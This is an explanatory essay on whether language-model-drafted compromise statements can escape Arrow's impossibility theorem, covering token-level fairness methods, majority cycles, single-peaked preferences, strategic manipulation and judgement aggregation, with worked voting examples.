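Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object to leaving the drafting to a prompt. The Habermas Machine addresses fairness only when its rule chooses between finished drafts. The generative query for slates prompts a model to maximise an objective, on the assumption that it will succeed. They argue that both methods give the model a new form of agenda control, because nobody can see how it interpreted the request, which trade-offs it made or which parts of the opinions it emphasised.

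Blair and Larson instead apply a fairness rule while the model writes the text. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Blair and Larson create a version of the model for each participant by including her opinion in the prompt. They multiply the probabilities that her version gives to each token of a statement to get the probability that it would write the whole statement. They use this number as her utility, a measure of how much she likes the statement.

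In one illustration, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear power. The sentence "We should invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio" has a utility of 0.56 for the first person and 0.63 for the second. Ending it with "prioritizing solar" instead lowers the utilities to 0.49 and 0.14. "We should go nuclear" has utilities of 0.20 and 0.60. The least-misery rule selects the diverse portfolio sentence.

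#### A fair lottery

Blair and Larson can prove a guarantee if the group accepts a lottery over statements. They choose the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities. Suppose two people give statement X a utility of 0.6 and Y a utility of 0, and a third person gives X 0 and Y 0.6. If X has probability *p*, the product is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is two-thirds, so the third person gets her statement one-third of the time.

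This lottery is in what economists call the core, which is a different standard from the veto core. Each coalition controls a share of the probability equal to its share of the participants. A lottery is in the core if no coalition could assign its own share in a way that leaves every member at least as well off and at least one member better off. In the example, the third person controls one-third of the probability. Assigning all of it to Y would give her an expected utility of 0.2, the same as she gets from the lottery.

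The guarantee holds only before the draw. If the group draws X, the statement is worth nothing to the third person, and if it draws Y, the statement is worth nothing to two people. A lottery divides the chances fairly between opposing sides, but the statement it selects may not be common ground.

The guarantee also covers only a limited set of texts. With only two choices for each of 50 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵ possible statements, too many to compare. Blair and Larson reduce the number by choosing several tokens at a time, and the lottery is then in the core relative to the statements that remain. They prove that this can discard statements that everyone likes better, with no limit on how much better.

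A language model also proposes the tokens that the search considers at each step. If it never proposes "refer" after "the system should", no participant's version can choose that word. The method therefore reduces the model's control over the options but doesn't remove it. The method's advantage over a prompt is that an outsider can list the rejected alternatives and recompute the choice.

#### A search for one statement

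For a single statement, Blair and Larson apply the least-misery rule to the participants' utilities and use two kinds of search. Beam search keeps the four most promising unfinished statements at each step and extends them. Finite lookahead examines sequences of four tokens before choosing the next token. Choosing the best single token each time would favour noncommittal words, but looking ahead allows a controversial opening if a suitable qualification follows. Blair and Larson acknowledge that neither search comes with a guarantee.

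The comparison of methods used three questions from the Habermas Machine's trials and the participants' original opinions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new statements and simulated the participants. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. A perplexity of 4 means the model gave each token a typical probability of one in four. The table shows the average perplexity for the simulated participant for whom the statement was least predictable.

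| Method | Perplexity for the worst-off participant |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, run with Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The comparison is biased towards the new methods, partly because beam search used this same measure to decide which unfinished statements to keep. The original Habermas Machine also ran on a different language model, Chinchilla, whose wording may be less predictable to Llama regardless of content. Blair and Larson mention this as a possible reason for its high score. The version that ran on Llama avoids that problem and still did worse than the search methods, but unlike the original, it had not been trained on people's rankings.

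### Does likelihood measure agreement?

Both the lottery and the search rely on the assumption that a person agrees more with statements that her version of the model is more likely to write. Blair and Larson tested this on 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. The model's probabilities matched a person's ratings better when it was given more of her written opinion. Blair and Larson describe the correlation as somewhat low even when the model was given the full text.

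Another test showed that the probabilities do respond to content. The test gave Llama pairs of sentences that differed in a word or two, such as a plan to eat chicken or tofu enchiladas. Telling Llama that the user was a vegetarian changed the probabilities most at "chicken" or "tofu". Telling it that the user favoured stricter gun laws had the same effect at "less" and "more" in a sentence about background checks for gun buyers.

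But a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Someone who wrote only about the cost of a policy may fully agree with a statement about its safety, but a model imitating her would be unlikely to mention safety. Stock phrases are probable for everyone. Longer statements also have lower utility, because each extra token multiplies the utility by a number below one. At a typical probability of one-half per token, a 20-token statement has a utility of about one in a million, and a 40-token statement about one in a trillion. Adding a qualification that everybody wants would therefore usually lower everybody's utility. The perplexity scores avoid this length penalty by averaging over tokens, but the lottery does not.

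Training a model on people's rankings seems to give better predictions than prompting alone. The Habermas Machine's reward model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, predicted how people would rank statements significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had only a prompt and the person's opinion (*habermas machine*). Both models are old, and a current one might do better from a prompt alone. Blair and Larson's method can also use personal models trained on each participant's preferences, though the group would first have to collect enough rankings from everyone.

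For now, Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions. Evidence that low perplexity reflects people's satisfaction with a statement is still missing, but it would be fairly easy to collect. Groups of five could write their opinions, then rank a beam search statement and a Habermas Machine statement without knowing which was which. If the least satisfied member of each group usually preferred the beam search statement, that would support using perplexity as a measure of satisfaction.

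## Do new compromise options escape Arrow's impossibility theorem?

A language model can keep writing new statements until it finds one that nearly everyone likes. If it succeeds, the choice of aggregation rule hardly matters. In the health example, plurality, instant runoff and Borda each picked a different norm, but all three would pick a fourth norm if all nine people ranked it first. Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed list of options, so a model that adds options might seem to escape it.

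### What the theorem rules out

Arrow looked for a rule that turns people's rankings of some options into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for such a rule:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
2. Social ordering: the result always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never runs in a circle.
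3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
4. Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options in the group ranking depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority rule meets all five conditions when there are two options, but Arrow proved that no rule does when there are three or more. Head-to-head majority voting breaks the second condition, because a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count breaks the fifth, because a voter can widen one option's lead over a rival by moving a third option between them.

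Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. A rule that fails one of its conditions for some combination of rankings may still cause no problems for a particular group, and the theorem does not show how often problems arise. Arrow called the conditions value judgments, and a group can give one up if it knows what it loses.

### One compromise settles a cycle and another reopens it

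Suppose Ana ranks three norms A-B-C, Ben ranks them B-C-A and Cleo ranks them C-A-B. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Whichever norm the group adopts, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

Now a model writes norm D, which all three rank second. D beats A because Ben and Cleo prefer it, beats B because Ana and Cleo do, and beats C because Ana and Ben do. D is therefore the Condorcet winner, and it also wins the Borda count with 6 points against 4 for each of the others. D gives the group a defensible choice that it lacked before, even though all three members still rank A, B and C as they did.

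The best argument for inventing new options is that they can help a group more than any way of counting votes on the old ones. This can happen when people disagree because each old option neglects somebody's main concern, and a new text meets several of those concerns. Classical voting theory takes the list of options as given, so it doesn't account for the benefit of improving that list.

But suppose the model goes on to write E, and the rankings become:

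| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | A-E-D-B-C |
| Ben | B-E-D-C-A |
| Cleo | C-D-A-B-E |

Ana and Ben prefer E to D, Ana and Cleo prefer A to E, and Ben and Cleo still prefer D to A. B and C also lose to D, so every norm now loses to at least one other and there is no Condorcet winner. Arrow's theorem applies to the list of five as it did to the list of three.

E is arguably a worse compromise than D, since Cleo ranks it last. The Borda count still picks D, with 7 points against 6 each for A, B and E and 5 for C. The Copeland rule also picks D, which wins three of its four contests. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, ties all five norms, because every contest ends two to one and a chain of wins (A beats E, E beats D, D beats B, B beats C, C beats A) connects each norm to every other. Whether E undoes the compromise therefore depends on the choice of rule, which the compromise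 was supposed to make unimportant.

Borda achieves its steadiness by violating the independence condition. A and C had equal scores before E was added. With E included, A leads C by 6 points to 5, although Ben and Cleo still prefer C to A.

An organiser could stop the model as soon as it has written D. But unless she fixed the number of drafts in advance, she has picked the result by deciding when to stop.

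### Do people choose the new options?

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested how attractive people find options added to a dilemma. They assembled 307 two-option moral dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations that AI systems may face. To each they added a compromise, which uses a concrete decision rule to keep a main aim from each side, and a "reframed" option, which changes the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone whose interests nobody had mentioned. People wrote the additions for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people then voted on each dilemma.

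One of the two new options won in 188 dilemmas (61%). Compromises won more often than reframed options. The new options won about as often when people wrote them (60.4%) as when GPT-5 did (62.2%). In film-based dilemmas about safety, however, the new options were rarely chosen, which may be a warning for groups that write norms about medicine doses.

On average, 15 language models chose a new option in 41.0% of cases when people had written the additions and in 82.0% when GPT-5 had. The two sets used different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the gap, but people's choices hardly varied between them. An organiser who uses a model to predict which drafts people will support should therefore check whether it overrates model-written compromises.

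When evaluators separately compared the compromises for quality, GPT-5's won 58.0% of their contests overall, while people's won 29.3%. But GPT-5's reframed options did no better than people's on feasibility (43.8% and 43.0%).

These votes do not show whether the new options created or removed a majority cycle, because each person chose one option and did not rank the others. They also do not show whether people who voted for something else could accept the compromise, which can win with only two votes when five people choose among four options.

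The Habermas Machine's trials are closer to a test of approval, since participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But the trials only compared the two sources of statements, so they didn't test what happens when a new option is added to a list. To test the effect on cycles, researchers could have people rank a list of options, then rank it again with a model's additions, and count how often each list has a Condorcet winner. A third list with additions written by people would show whether any effect depends on the model. Researchers could also measure approval by asking each person which options they could accept.

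### Does the group need a full ranking?

A group that adopts a norm needs one statement, not a ranking of the drafts it rejected. When D wins, A, B and C still beat one another in a cycle, but that doesn't affect which statement the group adopts. Arrow's requirement of a complete ordering can therefore seem unnecessary.

Dropping the requirement of a full ranking helps less than one might expect, because Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem holds for rules that only pick a winner or a set of acceptable options. Suppose a rule picks A from A, B and C in the original cycle. If the organiser then removes B, only A and C remain, and two of the three people prefer C. A rule that follows the majority when there are two options must switch from A to C, even though only a losing option was removed. The same problem arises if the rule picks B or C at the start.

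Arrow later defended the ordering condition by arguing that it makes the result independent of the path a group takes. With the cycle, the winner depends on the order of the votes, and it is always the norm left out of the first vote. If the group votes on A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B.

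A milder change is to require consistency only for strict preferences, not for ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that this leaves only rules under which some fixed set of people each hold a veto. If the rule also treats everyone equally, everyone has a veto, and two options tie whenever two people disagree about them. In the group of Ana, Ben and Cleo, options A, B, C and D would then all tie, so the group would lose even the compromise it had found.

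### Can deliberation put the options in order?

Cycles cannot occur if people see the options as points along one line, however much they disagree. In the health example, the norms run from refusing (A) through general information (B) to a full answer (C), and each of the nine people likes a norm less the further it lies from their favourite. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces an ordering, with the median voter's favourite first. Four of the nine people prefer A, two prefer B and three prefer C, so the median voter, the fifth person along the line, prefers B, which is the Condorcet winner.

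Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, invites readers to check that no such line fits the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle of three options last, but each of A, B and C is somebody's last choice.

John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that deliberation can bring preferences closer to this pattern. It is enough for people to agree on what the dispute is about, such as how much environmental protection to trade for cheaper electricity, and to place the options in the same order on that scale, even if they still disagree about what to do.

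*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants ranked three to five options before and after the event, on 13 issues in all. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share it fitted. The last two columns of the table cover ten of the issues and divide participants by their scores on a factual quiz taken afterwards.

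| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Share fitting one line, before | Average change | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | +14 points | +21 | +13 |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +12 points | +13 | +10 |
| High | 3 | 75% | −1 point | +8 | −11 |

The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, came on the question of how towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. Its four options ranged from full local control to a state requirement to share. The poll's organisers had half the participants discuss revenue sharing first and the other half second. In both halves, the rise came largely or entirely in the period when participants discussed that topic, so the discussion probably caused it.

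Participants' agreement about the best option fell slightly on average. It tended to fall more on issues where the shared ordering strengthened more, though the link was weak. List and colleagues conclude that participants came to agree on what their disagreement was about.

The polls are weaker evidence that deliberation removes cycles. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, so there was no cycle to remove, although the winner changed in eight cases. The claim relies instead on simulations in which a Condorcet winner became more likely as more people's preferences fit one line. Poliscidata's *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, a summary of later work, reports that Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy (2021) questioned whether rational deliberation always improves group preferences in this way.

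It is also unclear whether the effect carries over to groups whose members only read a model's drafts. A member could work out a common scale alone, and a model could help by writing options that differ only in degree along one scale. But whoever chooses the scale decides what the dispute is about. For example, a scale that runs from refusing to answer to answering in full leaves out the concern of the person worried about kidney disease.

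The more drafts there are, the harder it is for everyone's rankings to fit a shared line. Four of the six possible rankings of three options fit any given line, but only 16 of the 120 rankings of five options do. An organiser who asks for many varied compromises therefore makes it harder for deliberation to protect the group from cycles.

### When norms differ in more than one respect

Most norms have several parts. A norm for health questions might set both how much detail the system gives about doses and how strongly it urges users to see a doctor. Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 12 and each person prefers the norm closest to their ideal. Ana's ideal is (3, 2), Ben's is (9, 2) and Cleo's is (6, 8). The group starts with a reasonable compromise at (6, 4), and the organiser proposes three replacements in turn. The table shows each norm's distance from each person's ideal.

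| Norm | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | Starting point |
| (6, 1) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 | Ana and Ben |
| (1, 4) | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 | Ana and Cleo |
| (12, 9) | 11.4 | 7.6 | 6.1 | Ben and Cleo |

After three votes, each won by two to one, the group has a norm that all three people like less than the one they started with.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that such a group rarely has a majority winner. In the basic case with an odd number of people, the winning point must be one person's ideal, and the other people's ideals must pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. With three people, the ideals must lie on a straight line, so moving one slightly off the line leaves no winner. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when there is no winner and people prefer norms closer to their ideals, some series of majority votes leads from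 any point to any other.

These results give reason to doubt that a model will find a winning compromise if it searches long enough. No such compromise exists for Ana, Ben and Cleo, because for every possible norm, there is another that two of them prefer. A model also makes the manoeuvre easier, since it can write a presentable text for almost any point the organiser needs.

The results do not mean that real groups move randomly from one option to another. McKelvey's theorem applies to a long series of votes in which people always support the option closer to their own position, not to a single vote on a published list. List and colleagues also cite several studies that found majority cycles to be rare in practice, though they add that the field has not fully accepted this finding.

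### Can participants steer the drafts?

Even if no organiser manipulates the agenda, participants can affect which compromises the model writes. The process that turns written opinions into a final statement is one choice function, whatever its intermediate steps, so theorems about choice functions apply to all of it.

The most important of these is the theorem that Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that always picks a single winner, allows at least three options to win, lets people hold any ranking, and gives no one person her way every time. Under any such rule, there is some situation in which someone would get a better result by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard's version covers messages of any kind, including a paragraph of prose.

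Drafting a compromise gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the model writes a norm near the average of what people ask for, someone who wants more detail about doses can pull the norm her way by asking for even more than she wants. The median is harder to shift this way, as it was with the evaluators' ratings. The median also avoids Arrow's theorem, because people whose preferences lie on a single scale do not hold every possible ranking.

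A model that samples its words at random does not pick a single winner, so Arrow's theorem does not apply directly. Gibbard proved a similar limit for lotteries in 1977. With three or more options, any lottery that always selects a unanimous first choice and gives participants no reason to misrepresent their rankings must amount to drawing one participant at random and adopting their favourite, which produces no compromise.

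The order in which a group settles its list of options and its preferences also matters. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, compares two procedures. In one, participants fix the list first and then rank the options on it. Preventing manipulation of the list then comes close to requiring Arrow's independence condition. The only rule that satisfies both that condition and minimal demands for responsiveness declares every option equally good, whatever people want.

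In the other procedure, participants propose a list and rank all the admissible options at the same time. Vannucci shows that many rules then treat participants equally, respect unanimous rankings and resist manipulation, if people's preferences over group rankings are themselves single-peaked. But strong conflict, such as a cycle, occasionally leads to a stalemate, in which the rule may declare two options tied even though everyone prefers the same one.

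Groups that rank a model's drafts follow the riskier order, in which the options are listed before people rank them, except that a model writes the list. They could hardly switch to collecting rankings first, because nobody can rank every statement a model might write. A model could predict those rankings, but then the protection of the safer order would apply to the predictions rather than to people's actual rankings.

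#### How unstable are rules in practice?

If some loss of independence is unavoidable, it helps to know how large it is. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss by removing each option in turn, rerunning the rule and counting how many of the remaining pairs swap places. A score of 1 means no pair ever swaps, and 0 means every removal reverses the whole order.

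For the nine people in the health example, plurality scores 0 because it ranks the norms A-C-B, and removing any one of them reverses the order of the other two. The Borda count scores 1 if its tie between A and C goes to C, and two-thirds if the tie goes to A.

Sana and colleagues applied the measure to 1,070 Scottish local elections and to artificial ones. The Borda count consistently scored higher than plurality, two kinds of approval voting and the single transferable vote, which extends instant runoff to several winners. But the Borda count handles near-copies badly, and candidates in a local election are seldom that similar, so it may lose this advantage on a list of similar drafts.

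### Can a model add up how much people care?

Arrow let his rules use only rankings because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility largely depends on this restriction. Arrow's result still holds if a rule takes into account how strongly each person feels on her own private scale, but it no longer holds once those scales can be compared between people. A group can then use the additive rule if gains in satisfaction are comparable, or the least-misery rule if levels of satisfaction are.

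Some language model systems already estimate from an interview or a paragraph how strongly a person would support a proposal, which seems to supply the missing numbers. Conitzer and colleagues propose combining such predicted ratings using an explicitly stated function. But the comparison between one person's strength of support and another's then comes from the model.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each give 10 points to their favourite norm, 4 to the next and 0 to the last. A, B and C then tie with 14 points each. If the model judges from Ana's writing that she cares twice as much as the others and doubles her points to 20, 8 and 0, A wins with 24. If it doubles Ben's points instead, B wins with 24, and if it doubles Cleo's, C does. The rankings are the same every time, so the result depends only on whose feelings the model judges to be strongest. Someone who writes vividly could gain from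 this even if she cares no more than the others.

An organiser can compare the model's predicted ratings with the ratings people actually give. That shows whether the model predicts Ana's answers well, but not whether an 8 from Ana means as much as an 8 from Ben.

She could instead stretch everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 10. This is also a judgement about how people compare, since it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. It also makes the result depend again on which drafts are listed. If the model adds a draft that Ana rates twice as far below her favourite as C, her rescaled ratings for A, B and C become 10, 7 and 5. Her preference for A over C then counts half as much as before, even if nobody wants the new draft.

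### When a statement has several clauses

A collective statement usually makes several connected claims, and a group may try to build one by keeping whatever a majority accepts. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 why this can fail. Suppose the three people judge these claims:

| | Most users heed a warning | If most users heed a warning, the system should state doses | The system should state doses |
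|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but the majority accepts a premise and the rule that leads from it to a conclusion while rejecting the conclusion.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can give complete and consistent judgements for every group if it treats all participants equally and decides every claim in the same way, using only people's views on that claim.

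A model that writes fluent text would probably hide the inconsistency by leaving something out. If it keeps the premise and the rule, readers will conclude that the system should state doses. If it reports only the majority's verdict on the third claim, they will conclude the opposite. Both texts are coherent, and a majority supports every claim in them. Reporting how many people support each claim would let readers see the conflict.

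Collective Constitutional AI scored principles one at a time, which can also produce an inconsistent set, since two popular principles can conflict. Voting on complete statements avoids this problem if each statement is consistent, but the group then has to choose among several statements, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

### Which condition does each escape give up?

Writing a new option does not weaken any of Arrow's conditions. It gives the group a different set of rankings to work with, and these may or may not be easier to combine. A good compromise such as D can settle a particular dispute, but no procedure can promise to find one for every group. To guarantee a result, the group has to give something up:

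| Supposed escape | What the group gives up |
|---|---|
| Relying on a compromise that beats every other option | Unrestricted domain, because some groups have no such compromise |
| Choosing one statement without ranking the rest | Social ordering, and in practice independence too, because losing options can still change the choice |
| Arranging the options along one line | Unrestricted domain |
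| Choosing among the drafts with the Borda count or the proportional veto core | Independence, because the other drafts affect the result |
| Ranking all admissible statements while settling the list | Independence, and sometimes weak Pareto |
| Adding up predicted ratings | Arrow's restriction to rankings, and independence too if the ratings are rescaled to fit the list |
| Voting on premises and deducing the conclusion | List and Pettit's requirement that views on a claim alone decide that claim |
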